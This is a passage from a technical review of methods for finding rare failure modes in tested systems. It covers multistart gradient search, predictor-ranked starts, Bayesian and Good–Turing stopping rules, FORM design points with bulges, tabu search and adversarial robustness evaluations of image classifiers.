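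Any system with differentiable outputs could use the same procedure. For the drones, the outputs might be their positions at the end of the flight. In the two-peak example, the only output is the severity, so the random direction is either up or down. From 0 with steps of 2, a downward direction leads to −2 and then to −4, in the rare basin. With steps of 1, the procedure stops at −2, and the search climbs back to the common failure.

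### What robustness evaluations use now

Uniform noise with a few restarts remains common. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) start every run of their attack from uniform noise. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses PGD from three random starts and keeps the worst result for each picture. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) attacks what four agents see as they navigate a small grid, and reports that using five random starts instead of one lowered the agents' success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts raised the attack's success rate but did not change which type of network looked more vulnerable. Better starts could still change that result,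 since Tashiro and colleagues saw their ranking change only when they replaced the uniform starts.

Many evaluations get their variety from the objective rather than from the starting points. In the attack of Xie and colleagues, restarts alternate between first raising the probability of the strongest wrong label and first lowering the probability of the right one. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks. Two of the four run the same search, Auto-PGD, on different measures of severity. With one measure, the search was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, but with the other it was up to 89 points behind. A bad severity measure can therefore weaken a search far more than bad starts. Auto-PGD also restarts within a run, but *Neither Adversarial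 Training Nor Purification* (2026) explains that it does so from the best point found so far, to refine the search there. These restarts help it climb the current peak but do little to help it find another.

Some evidence suggests that the start makes no difference. *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (2024) found that PGD reached the same robust accuracy from random starts as from two kinds of start produced by a quick one-step attack, one carried over from elsewhere and the other computed for the model under test. This is compatible with Tashiro and colleagues' results, because a start that already follows the attack's own gradient adds little variety, as their figure of 0.43 showed.

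Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, studied which output directions lead to successful attacks. On 11 defended classifiers, the successful directions were unevenly spread, and their bias differed between classifiers. Their method therefore uses random directions for the first start and then favours directions that have worked. It reached lower robust accuracy than earlier methods with about a tenth of the steps, although part of this reduction came from giving up on images that were hard to attack. The method is sensible for a tester who wants any failure, but it has a drawback for finding rare failure modes, because a direction that has worked often is more likely to lead to a failure the search has already found.

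Informed starts also help in other settings. *WMAttack* (2026) tested 104 combinations of game and attack on game-playing agents, and found that its informed starts gave better final results than random ones in most of them. *GuidedRay* (2026) attacks classifiers that return only the predicted label. Its starting directions were more varied than those of an earlier attack, and it found a successful one more often and with fewer queries.

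To compare such methods fairly, the tester has to count the computation used to choose the start. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared more than 100 attack implementations under the same limit on the number of model queries. They argue that without such a limit, comparisons favour attacks that use more computation, for example on restarts.

### Ranking starts with a predictor

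If a tester can guess with little computation which inputs will cause a failure, it makes sense to draw many candidates and start from those that seem most likely to cause one. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a neural network to predict the probability that an agent fails from a given initial condition. They drew 1,000 or 10,000 conditions from the input distribution, tested the agent on the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this with new draws until the agent failed. They did not follow this with a gradient search, but a tester could use the same ranking to choose starting points for one.

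A good agent provides few failures for the predictor to learn from. One of Uesato and colleagues' agents controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. After roughly 300,000 episodes of training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They therefore trained the predictor on failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. This works if the same situations are difficult for weak and strong versions of the agent. The predictor can be badly wrong about how often the final agent fails, as long as it correctly ranks situations by how likely the agent is to fail in them.

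They tested five humanoid agents and five that drove a simulated car on randomly generated tracks. These are the median numbers of episodes needed to find a failure:

| System under test | Random testing | Predictor-ranked | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. Stricter selection, from ten times as many candidates, lowered the medians further, to 3 and 11 episodes. But these figures measure the time to the first failure, so a method that found the same kind of failure every time could do equally well.

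Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not sufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, evaluated it independently on a car's braking controller and found that the predictor's quality varied greatly with the training process. They attribute this to controllers improving unsteadily during training, which means earlier failures may be of little use in predicting how the final version fails. When the predictor worked, it was still very effective. In one experiment it needed an average of 24 episodes to find a failure, while random testing needed about 30,000.

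### When the highest-scoring starts mislead

A high score shows that an input is close to failing by some measure, but not which failure the search will reach from there. The test function of Kinnear and DiazDelaO in which the system fails if $x_1$ reaches 4 or $x_2$ reaches 5 makes this easy to calculate. It is piecewise linear, and its severity is the larger of

$$s_1 = \begin{cases} 0.1x_1 - 0.85 & x_1 \le 3.5 \\ x_1 - 4 & x_1 > 3.5 \end{cases} \qquad s_2 = \begin{cases} x_2 - 2.3 & x_2 \le 2 \\ 0.1x_2 - 0.5 & x_2 > 2 \end{cases}$$

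The threshold is zero, and the two failures have probabilities of about 0.000032 and 0.0000003.

A gradient search follows whichever term is larger. It moves toward the less probable failure if it starts where $x_2$ is above $1.45 + 0.1x_1$, as about 7.5 per cent of random draws do.

The trouble is that $s_2$ rises steeply until $x_2 = 2$ and then almost levels off. A draw with $x_2 = 2$ scores −0.3 while it is still 3 units from failing, and $x_1$ would have to be 3.7 to score as well. About 200 times as many draws have $x_2$ above 2 as have $x_1$ above 3.7. If the tester keeps only the highest-scoring draws, nearly all of them lead to the less probable failure:

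| Starts kept | Share leading to the more probable failure | Starts for a 95 per cent chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| All random draws | 92.5% | 2 |
| Top 5% by severity | 11% | About 25 |
| Top 1% | 0.9% | About 320 |
| Top 0.1% | 7% | About 42 |
| Top 0.01% | 50% | 5 |

The share rises again in the last two rows because the selection there is so strict that many of the remaining draws have almost failed already. But if the score is the severity itself, finding each start from the top 0.01 per cent takes about 10,000 simulations.

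The same function shows how a predictor trained on weaker agents could go wrong. If an earlier version of the system had failed at a severity of −0.3 instead of zero, more than 99 per cent of its failures would have come from large values of $x_2$, whereas 99 per cent of the final system's failures come from large values of $x_1$. A predictor trained on the earlier version would learn to look for failures at large values of $x_2$, where few of the final system's failures occur.

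Methods that gradually shift a population of samples towards higher severity can miss the more probable failure in the same way. Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran one of them, sequential importance sampling, 100 times on this function. The estimated failure probabilities formed two clusters, depending on whether a run had found the more probable failure.

Ranking can instead make a search miss the rare failure. In the two-peak example, keeping the top 5 per cent of ordinary draws by severity reduces the rare basin's share from 0.62 per cent to about 0.08 per cent and raises the number of starts needed from 481 to about 3,800. Most of the selected draws lie near the common peak. If the tester ranks uniform draws between −5 and 5 in the same way, the share stays at 25 per cent, so the loss depends on where the candidates come from as well as on the score.

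A simple safeguard is to choose only half of the starts by score and draw the rest at random. With the top 5 per cent of draws in the piecewise-linear function, this gives each of the two failures roughly half of the starts, and five starts are enough for a 95 per cent chance of finding a given one. In general, such a mixture needs at most about twice as many starts as the better of the two methods would need alone. It also helps to select candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. To estimate the probability of failure, Uesato and colleagues kept each candidate with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failing. This gave low-scoring inputs some chance of selection, whereas they had none when only the top candidate was chosen.

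### Starts from logs and known failures

The last option is to start from inputs that have caused trouble before, such as crashes in earlier tests or near misses in operation. These inputs are realistic and take little effort to obtain, and searching from them directly tests whether an old fault has returned. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes several training methods for image classifiers that do something similar. They store the attack on each picture and start the next round from it, which makes a single step more effective.

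Uesato and colleagues also tested agents on every initial condition that had caused a failure during training, starting with the most recent. For the median humanoid agent, this found a failure after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. But one of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle all of its recorded failures and was still vulnerable to others, so replaying them found nothing. The method never worked for the driving agents. They had trained on deliberately difficult tracks, and fewer than 20 of the recorded failures were on tracks that could occur in the test.

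The tester can fit a distribution to old failures and draw new starts from it, instead of replaying those failures exactly. Vardhan and Sztipanovits did this for the braking controller with a mixture of normal distributions. The mixture needed about 6 episodes per failure in the experiment where the predictor needed 24, although both learned from the same training data. They could also add examples from experts or real traffic to the mixture's training data, and update the mixture as they found new failures. But the mixture mostly generates inputs similar to the examples it was fitted to, and the number of episodes per failure does not measure how varied the failures are.

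The value of a log therefore depends on which failures it happens to contain. In the two-peak example, a log of 1,000 failures from ordinary operation has a 54 per cent chance of including the rare failure at least once. If it does, one search started from that entry finds the rare peak; otherwise, every search started from the log ends at the common peak.

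## How many starts to run and when to stop

Testers almost never know how many failures a system has, so they can't run the search from new starts until they have found them all. Instead, they have to use the results to decide when to stop, mainly by looking at how often a run still ends somewhere new.

### Multistart step by step

Lagaris and Tsoulos, in *Stopping Rules for Box-Constrained Stochastic Global Optimization*, set out multistart as a loop for finding the minima of a function. For failures, the loop is:

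1. Draw a start from the starting distribution.
2. Run the search from there until it stops.
3. Compare the endpoint with the earlier ones and decide whether it is new.
4. Update the number of runs $n$, the number of distinct endpoints $w$, and the number of runs that ended at each.
5. Decide whether to go on, and if so return to step 1.

Every start must be an independent draw from the same distribution, because the counts estimate basin shares, which change with the distribution. Runs that end at harmless peaks also count, so the formulas below estimate the total number of peaks, including harmless ones.

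The loop wastes runs because it keeps returning to peaks with large basins. Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, describe a variant that saves many runs. The tester evaluates many random points, keeps only the best ones, groups neighbouring points into clusters and runs one search per cluster. But one cluster can contain several peaks, and a single search finds only one of them. Keeping only the highest-scoring points can also reduce the share of points that lead to the failure the tester is missing, as it did in the two-peak example.

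### Deciding whether an endpoint is new

Two runs rarely stop at the same input, so the tester needs a rule for when two endpoints are the same failure. The simplest rule is to count endpoints within some distance of each other as one failure. Suppose the two-peak search takes steps with $\eta = 0.8$ and stops at the first failing input. A run that reaches the common failure from the left stops between 1.4 and 1.53, and a run from the right stops between 2.47 and 2.6. With a limit of half a unit, the tester would count this one failure as two, and with a limit of seven units, would count the common and rare failures as one.

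A second method is to simulate the midpoint between two endpoints. If the midpoint is safe, there is a valley between them, and the tester counts two failures. The midpoint of 1.5 and 2.5 is 2, which is the peak, so they count as one failure. The midpoint of 2 and −4 is −1, where the severity is only 0.5, so they count as two. Each comparison takes one simulation, and the tester needs to compare a new endpoint with only one representative of each group.

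The midpoint test can count one failure as several if its inputs form a curved region. Suppose a system with two inputs fails whenever the input is more than 4 units from the origin, and the search returns four endpoints evenly spaced around a circle of radius 5 centred on the origin. The midpoint between two neighbours is about 3.5 units from the origin, where the system is safe, so the test counts four failures. With five evenly spaced endpoints, the midpoints are just over 4 units out, so every endpoint links to its neighbours and the test counts one failure. The test can also miss a narrow valley that lies to one side of the midpoint. Checking several points along the line makes this less likely.

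The third method is to group failures by what the system does, such as the direction in which a pendulum falls or the wrong label given to an image. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, used labels to compare their new attack with Auto-PGD. The two attacks aimed at different wrong labels on 6 per cent of the pictures where both succeeded, and on 96 per cent of the pictures where only the new attack succeeded. Grouping by behaviour gives categories that a developer can use, but it merges failures that have different causes and the same outcome.

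Yamamura and colleagues also measured how spread out the points of a search were. They linked points closer together than some distance, measured how strongly the links formed clusters, and averaged the result over all distances up to the size of the allowed region. They applied this to the last ten points within a run and not to endpoints, but varying the distance is useful for endpoints too. If the number of groups changes a lot with the distance limit, a single count is unreliable.

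### The rule of Boender and Rinnooy Kan

Boender and Rinnooy Kan treat each run as a draw that ends at peak $i$ with a probability equal to its basin share. They then make two assumptions about what the tester believes before the first run. Every number of peaks is equally likely, and for any given number of peaks, every combination of basin shares that adds up to one is equally likely. Bayes' theorem then gives

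$$\text{expected number of peaks} = \frac{w(n-1)}{n-w-2}$$

$$\text{expected unseen share} = \frac{w(w+1)}{n(n-1)}$$

$$\Pr(\text{no peak left to find}) = \prod_{i=1}^{w}\frac{n-1-i}{n-1+i}$$

The unseen share is the combined basin share of all peaks that no run has reached, so it is also the chance that the next run reaches a new peak. The first formula applies only when $n > w+2$.

Suppose 100 runs have ended at 5 distinct peaks. The expected number of peaks is $5 \times 99 / 93$, or 5.3. The expected unseen share is $30/9{,}900$, or 0.3 per cent, and the probability that every peak has been found is 74 per cent. These results depend only on the number of runs, $n$, and the number of distinct peaks found, $w$, so they are the same whether each peak came up 20 times or one came up 96 times and the other four once each.

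Since $w$ comes from the grouping, a different way of grouping the same 100 endpoints can change the conclusion completely:

| Groups counted in 100 runs | Expected number of peaks | Expected unseen share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.06% |
| 5 | 5.3 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 25 | 4.2% |
| 50 | 103 | 26% |

A tester who sorts failures into too many groups will keep searching for peaks that don't exist, and one who sorts them into too few will stop early.

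Boender and Rinnooy Kan turn the formulas into several stopping rules. The best known is to stop when the expected number of peaks, rounded to a whole number, equals the number found. By their formula, this takes $2w^2+3w+2$ runs for $w$ peaks, which is 7 runs for one peak, 67 for five and 20,302 for a hundred. *A stochastic optimization algorithm for analyzing planar central and balanced configurations* (2020) criticizes Bayesian stopping rules in general because they can require more searches than the square of the number of minima found.

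Even after this many runs, the rule stops when its own formula gives only a 61 to 71 per cent probability that the search is complete. *Machine-learning-based sampling method for exploring local energy minima of interstitial species* (2020) provides a check on a crystal with six known energy minima. The rule would stop after 92 runs, and a third of the trials with random starts would by then have missed at least one minimum. This is close to the formula's 63 per cent chance of completeness for six peaks and 92 runs.

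The tester can also weigh the effort of another run against the harm of missing a peak. If missing a peak is as bad as doing 1,000 more runs, the tester continues as long as the next run has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a new peak. With five peaks, this means stopping after 174 runs. Boender and Rinnooy Kan tried four such rules on standard test functions with between 2 and 10 minima. On the function with 10, only the rule with a fixed penalty for missing any minima ran long enough to find the last one, and it then continued for twice as long as necessary.

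Lagaris and Tsoulos compared stopping rules on 21 functions, with 100 repeats each. The rounding rule found all the minima of most functions, but on one artificial function with 100 minima it stopped after finding 12 on average. To stop at 12, it must have made at least 326 runs, nearly all of which returned to minima already found. A rule of their own found 95 of the 100, but used about 1,100 times as many function evaluations.

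### Why the rule fails on the two-peak example

If the starts come from the input distribution, there is a 96 per cent chance that the first seven runs of the two-peak search all end at the common failure. The rounding rule then stops the search, and the tester reports a single failure.

Even after 100 runs, there is a 54 per cent chance that only the common failure has appeared. In that case ($n = 100$, $w = 1$), the rule gives a 98 per cent probability that no other failure exists and an expected unseen share of 0.02 per cent. The true unseen share is 0.62 per cent, about 31 times as large.

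This happens because the rule assumes that all combinations of shares are equally likely. With two peaks, the smaller basin's share would then average 25 per cent and have only a 1.2 per cent chance of being below 0.62 per cent, and 100 runs would all end at the same peak only 2 per cent of the time. Under the rule, 100 identical endpoints therefore count as strong evidence for a single peak, although the actual surface produces them more than half the time.

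A tester who suspected small basins would draw a different conclusion from the same runs. If they had initially thought it equally likely that the surface had one peak or two with the shares in the example, the probability of a second peak would still be 35 per cent after 100 identical endpoints. Boender and Rinnooy Kan acknowledge that the uniform assumption is wrong for a user who has specific information about the shares, and point to results for other assumptions, which take more computation. The soft-disc measurements are one reason to expect very unequal shares when there are many inputs.

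Choosing better starting points helps more here than improving the stopping formula. The rule works with any starting distribution, as long as the tester remembers that the basins' shares depend on that distribution. With starts drawn uniformly between −5 and 5, the rare basin's share is 25 per cent, and the chance that the rounding rule stops after seven identical endpoints falls from 96 to 13 per cent.

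### Estimates without assumptions about the shares

The *Good–Turing estimate* of the unseen share is the number of endpoints seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 100 runs give five peaks and two of them came up once each, the estimate is 2 per cent. If each of the five came up 20 times, the estimate is zero. It uses the number of times each peak came up, which Boender and Rinnooy Kan's formulas do not, and it requires no assumption about the number of peaks or the sizes of their basins.

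Its weakness is noise, as de Amorim (2026), in *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, points out for small numbers of runs. The two-peak example shows how bad this can be even with 100:

| Times the rare failure appears in 100 runs | Chance | Good–Turing estimate | True unseen share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 54% | 0 | 0.62% |
| Once | 34% | 1% | 0 |
| Twice or more | 13% | 0 | 0 |

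On average, the estimate is very close to the true unseen share (0.34 per cent against 0.33 per cent). But in 87 per cent of cases it is wrong, either because it is zero while the rare failure is still missing or because it is above zero just after the search has found everything.

Like the Bayesian rule, the Good–Turing estimate applies only to the search that produced the counts. *Estimating the Number of Stable Configurations for the Generalized Thomson Problem* (2015) uses it to estimate how many stable arrangements of points a search has missed, and assumes that a different gradient-based optimiser would not change the probabilities much. That assumption would fail badly for the soft discs, whose basins depended heavily on the optimiser.

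A tester who knows how many runs they made can make a plainer statement. By the formula for the chance that every run misses a peak, 100 independent runs have at least a 95 per cent chance of hitting any particular basin with a share of at least 3 per cent. In the two-peak example this is true and not misleading, because the rare basin's share is well below 3 per cent. Covering smaller basins at the same confidence takes more runs: 299 for a limit of 1 per cent and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1 per cent.

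The statement covers only one basin that the tester fixes in advance, and it doesn't mean that the runs have probably hit every basin of that size. If a surface has 33 basins with a share of 3 per cent each, 100 runs miss 1.6 of them on average, and miss at least one about 82 per cent of the time. A stronger statement holds when all the runs agree. If the next 99 runs end at the same peak as the first, the combined share of all other peaks is below 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, however many there are.

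A tester who only wants the most severe failure can use another result that needs no assumptions about the shares. De Amorim studies k-means++, an algorithm that sorts data into clusters and, like a failure search, depends on where it starts. Before any runs, each of $r$ independent runs is equally likely to be the single best, so the chance that the last one beats all the others is at most $1/r$. The expected number of improvements therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of runs, and after $r$ runs, a tester needs more than $1.7r$ further runs to expect another improvement. De Amorim's rule computes the $1/r$ limit, the Good–Turing estimate and a third bound, and stops the search when the smallest of the three falls below a chosen tolerance. On 34 data sets, the rule balanced the number of runs against the quality of the result better than three older rules and the usual fixed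 numbers of runs.

Such a rule is unsuitable for finding every failure mode. The two peaks in the example are equally severe, so a run that finds the rare failure doesn't count as an improvement.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

With a fixed number of simulations, the tester can start more runs or make each run longer. If $q(L)$ is the chance that a run of $L$ simulations finds a given failure, and this chance is small, the best run length is roughly the $L$ that maximizes $q(L)/L$.

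In the two-peak example, runs that stop at the first failure use most of their simulations on the gentle slope of the common peak. The rare peak is steeper, and with $\eta = 0.8$ no start in its basin needs more than four steps. If the tester stops every run after a few steps, the number of simulations needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding the rare failure changes as follows:

| Limit on steps per run | Chance that a run finds the rare failure | Simulations needed |
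|---|---|---|
| 0 (random testing) | 0.006% | 51,000 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 18,000 |
| 2 | 0.13% | 6,700 |
| 3 | 0.47% | 2,600 |
| 4 | 0.62% | 2,400 |
| None | 0.62% | 5,800 |

A limit of four steps more than halves the work. The common failure is still easy to find, because about 19 per cent of the short runs reach it. But the right limit depends on the step length and on a peak the tester hasn't found yet. With $\eta = 0.2$, the same limit lowers the chance of finding the rare failure to 0.03 per cent per run, and the tester needs about 45,000 simulations, almost as many as random testing needs. Longer runs therefore make sense until the tester has seen how many steps successful runs take.

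Additional starts can add little to an attack's success rate. In 2022, Yamamura and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on 64 defended image classifiers, first with one 100-step run per picture and then with five. The first run started from the centre of the allowed changes and the others from uniform noise. The four additional runs raised the success rate by less than 0.4 percentage points on 63 of the classifiers and by 0.94 points on the other.

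Their own attack used *conjugate gradients*, which mix the current slope with earlier search directions. A single run of it did at least as well as five runs of Auto-PGD on about three-quarters of the classifiers. The difference was largest on the classifier where additional starts had also helped most:

| Attack | Success rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, 1 run | 48.73% | 6 min 45 s |
| Auto-PGD, 5 runs | 49.67% | 22 min 6 s |
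| Conjugate gradient, 1 run | 53.40% | 6 min 57 s |
| Conjugate gradient, 5 runs | 55.77% | 21 min 16 s |

On this classifier, Auto-PGD's success rate rose quickly and then almost stopped rising, while the conjugate gradient attack was still finding new failures near its last step. Stopping runs early would therefore miss few of the failures Auto-PGD finds, but more of those the conjugate gradient attack finds. The conjugate gradient attack also switched to another wrong label at least once on 42 per cent of pictures, compared with 1.4 per cent for Auto-PGD. The additional Auto-PGD runs started from uniform noise, which Tashiro and colleagues found to spread the outputs poorly, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what well-spread starts could do.

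A tester can also run several searches side by side and give more steps to the promising ones, instead of fixing the length of each search in advance. De Amorim describes such a method for k-means, but says that the runs finish so quickly that the method has few chances to choose between them. Searches that take hundreds of steps allow more of these choices. A tester who wants rare failures should not judge searches only by the severity they have reached so far, because the extra steps would then go to the failures that are easiest to reach by following the gradient.

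### The logit-pairing case

A defended classifier can look safe only because the attack on it stopped too soon. *Adversarial logit pairing* trains a classifier to give similar scores to a picture and an attacked version of it. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reported the best results of its time on ImageNet. Its classifier labelled 27.9 per cent of pictures correctly when an attacker tried to make it choose a particular wrong label, compared with 1.5 per cent for an earlier defence.

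In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the classifier that the method's developers had released. Its evaluation code ran PGD for 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 steps lowered accuracy significantly. With their own version of PGD, which ran until it converged or reached 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, and the attack produced the intended wrong label for 98.6 per cent of pictures. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1 per cent.

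They also plotted the surface that the attack climbs. Around some pictures it was bumpier than for an ordinary classifier, and the attack generally needed more steps to converge. The training had made failures slower to reach but had not removed them. The developers accepted the result but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. The earlier figure of 27.9 per cent and the later one of 0.6 per cent may therefore have been measured on different networks.

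Engstrom and colleagues changed the number of steps and did not report using more starts. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) recommends both many random restarts and a systematic search over the attack's settings. Longer runs help when severity is still rising as the search stops, while more starts help when the search has reached a harmless local maximum. A tester can tell which problem they have by plotting severity against the number of steps.

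### Restarts in falsification tools

*ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) describes how several tools handled starts in an annual friendly competition for software that looks for failures in control systems. Breach first tried up to 64 inputs at the extremes of the allowed range, then enough evenly spread ones to bring the total to 100. It then ran a gradient-free local search from the most severe of them. S-TaLiRo mostly used an optimiser that determined automatically when to restart. Zlscheck computed gradients by automatic differentiation, which required its developers to rewrite all the models in another language.

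Ernst and colleagues note that if Breach consistently found a failure within its first 100 simulations, the problem was probably trivial. A tester can apply the same check to a gradient search by recording how many starts are already failures before any climbing.

Seven tools took part in the 2025 edition, according to the *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). Three fit a fast approximate model to a few simulations, look for failures in the model, check them on the real system, and refit the model if the failures don't occur there. Another, ForeSee, makes many short climbs. It chooses one part of the requirement to target, runs CMA-ES for ten generations, and uses the result to decide which part to target next.

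The competition gave each tool ten attempts at each requirement, normally with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt, and its report gives the number of attempts that found a failure. The ten attempts are a form of multistart, but the score counts only successes, so a tool that finds the same failure ten times scores the same as one that finds ten different failures. The results are therefore a good guide to how reliably a tool finds any failure, but they give little information about how many kinds it finds.

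A 2025 result shows that a real tool can underestimate the failures its search has missed. Part-X divides the input space into regions, fits a statistical model in each, and calculates bounds on the share of inputs that fail. On a requirement about the gap between the last two cars in a line of five, it found no failure in ten attempts, and its 95 per cent upper bound on the failing share was zero. With the same fixed input format, another tool, FReaK, found a failure in all ten of its attempts, after about 1,350 simulations on average. As with the Bayesian rule on the two-peak example, the bound was only as reliable as the model's assumptions about the parts of the input space where the search had found no failures.

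## Steering away from failures already found

Multistart keeps returning to the same failures because its runs are independent. A tester can avoid much of this repetition by using earlier results to change where later runs start or the objective they maximize.

### First-order reliability and a surface with two design points

Structural engineers met this problem early because one of their standard methods relies on finding the design point. The *first-order reliability method* estimates the probability of failure in three steps:

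1. Transform the inputs so that they are independent and standard normal.
2. Find the design point $u^*$, the failing input nearest the origin, and its distance $\beta$ from the origin.
3. Replace the curved boundary between safe and failing inputs with its tangent at $u^*$, and calculate the probability of landing beyond the tangent.

A standard normal input has the same bell curve in every direction, so the chance that it lies more than $\beta$ units along the direction of $u^*$ is $\Phi(-\beta)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

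Papaioannou and Straub (2024), in *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes*, apply the method to a system with two inputs that fails when

$$G(u) = 5 - u_2 - 0.5\,(u_1 - 0.1)^2 \le 0$$

The boundary is a parabola that opens downwards. The origin lies inside it, and the two arms pass on either side at nearly the same distance, so there are two design points:

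| | Left arm | Right arm |
|---|---|---|
| Design point | (−2.741, 0.965) | (2.916, 1.036) |
| Distance from the origin | 2.91 | 3.09 |
| First-order probability of failure | 0.0018 | 0.0010 |

The regions beyond the two tangents hardly overlap, so their combined probability is about 0.0028. Papaioannou and Straub's simulation with 100 million samples gave 0.0030. The tangent estimate is slightly low because the parabola curves away from its tangents towards the origin, so some failing inputs lie beyond neither tangent. An engineer who found only the left design point would miss about 40 per cent of the failure probability.

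A common search for a design point makes exactly this mistake if it always starts at the origin. At each step, it replaces $G$ with its tangent plane and jumps to the point nearest the origin where the plane is zero:

$$u_{k+1} = \frac{\nabla G(u_k)\cdot u_k - G(u_k)}{\|\nabla G(u_k)\|^2}\,\nabla G(u_k)$$

From the origin, the search moves to (−0.49, 4.95), (−2.25, 3.78), (−2.71, 1.15) and then almost exactly to the left design point. Running it again gives the same result.

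For some systems, engineers can list the failure modes in advance and search for each design point separately. Papaioannou and Straub do this for a steel frame with four known ways to collapse. Their combined first-order estimate of the probability of failure is 0.00056, compared with 0.00053 from simulation. But the parabola has a single formula, which doesn't show that there are two design points to find. Real structures can have the same problem. *Treatment of Multiple Design Points in Reliability Methods* (1998) describes a ten-storey building with a tuned mass damper, a device that reduces swaying, in which more than one design point contributes significantly to the probability of failure.

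### Adding a bulge

Der Kiureghian and Dakessian proposed a remedy in 1998. After finding a design point, they raise $G$ around it so that the inputs there look safe, and search again. The documentation of an open-source reliability library, OpenTURNS's *MultiFORM*, gives the formula for this *bulge*:

$$B(u) = s\,\big(r^2 - \|u - u^*\|^2\big)^2$$

The scale $s$ sets the height of the bulge, and the radius $r$ sets how far it extends, beyond which the surface is unchanged. Each new design point gets its own bulge. The probability of failure is the probability of landing beyond at least one of the tangents.

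For the parabola, take $r = 3.2$ and $s = 0.2$. The left design point is 2.91 units from the origin, so the bulge just covers the origin and tilts the surface there. The same search now moves from the origin to (1.45, −0.15), (2.89, 2.13), (2.91, 1.04) and on to the right design point. The second search takes about as much computation as the first, and the engineer doesn't have to guess a better starting point.

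A third search, with a bulge on each design point, can find a false design point. The raised surface at the edge of the left bulge creates a point, at about (−1.5, 3.8), that is nearer the origin than its neighbours. This point is a failing input but not a separate failure mode. The engineer can check this by removing the bulges and restarting the search from that point, which leads back to the left design point in two steps.

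According to OpenTURNS, the search can fail and the list of design points can be incomplete. It is reasonable to stop after several searches in a row find only false points, but this doesn't prove that the list is complete.

### A bulge of the wrong size

The two-peak example shows how much depends on the radius. Suppose the tester has found the common failure at 2 and subtracts a bulge of height 4 from the severity around it:

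$$4\left(1 - \frac{(y-2)^2}{r^2}\right)^2 \quad \text{for } |y-2| < r$$

The next search starts from 0 and climbs the changed surface in small steps.

| Radius of the bulge | Endpoint | Original severity there |
|---|---|---|
| No bulge | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.95 | 0.51 |
| 6 | −4 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −4.7 | 0.65 |

With a radius of 3, the bulge ends inside the common basin. The search moves down the bulge until it meets the original slope, which still rises towards 2, and stops there at a false peak. With a radius of 8, the bulge is so steep at −4 that it removes the rare peak, and the search stops beyond where that peak was. For a bulge of this height, any radius from about 4.6 to 6.9 works, but choosing one requires knowing roughly how far away the next failure is.

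Recording the original severity at every step reduces the risk, because with a radius of 8 the search passes through the rare failure on its way to −4.7.

### Tabu lists

The tester can also leave the surface unchanged and keep a *tabu list* of inputs already tried, which the search is forbidden to revisit. Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues (2015) use one to test control software for cars in *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*. Because two continuous inputs are almost never identical, they first restrict the input signals to a grid of times and values.

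The search simulates a random selection of the current signal's neighbours, which each differ from it by one grid step at one point in time. It moves to the most severe neighbour and adds every signal it has simulated to the list. With a small probability, it accepts a less severe neighbour, which helps it leave a local peak. When progress stalls, it restarts from a random signal that isn't on the list. If all the restarts fail, it makes the grid finer and continues.

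Deshmukh and colleagues compared their tool with S-TaLiRo on four models. On one, the failure appeared only when eight inputs were each in the right tenth of their range, a combination that random inputs reach once in 100 million draws. With an even grid, their tool found the failure after 2,058 simulations, while S-TaLiRo had not found it after 3,000. With an uneven grid, their tool needed 233. But that grid allowed each input just four values, including both ends of the range, so a random grid point had the right combination about once in 65,536 draws. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that engineers can easily supply such values. S-TaLiRo was faster on two of the three versions of a requirement for an engine model.

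Their search stops at the first failure, so the list prevents repeated simulations but does not help find a second failure. If the search continued on a grid with steps of 0.1, it could report the common failure in the two-peak example 13 times, once for each grid point it contains. To find separate failures, the tester has to exclude a whole neighbourhood around each one, and the size of that neighbourhood is as hard to choose as the radius of a bulge.

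### Searches that repel one another

A tester who runs many searches in parallel can make them push each other apart. *Stein variational gradient descent*, a method from Bayesian statistics, does this with $n$ searches that climb the same objective $J$. Search $i$ moves by

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(x_j,x_i)\,\nabla J(x_j) + \frac{2}{h}\,(x_i-x_j)\,k(x_j,x_i)\Big], \qquad k(x,x') = e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/h}$$

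The first term moves each search uphill, following an average of the slopes at nearby searches, and the second pushes it away from those searches. Both effects fade with distance at a rate set by $h$, the *bandwidth*.

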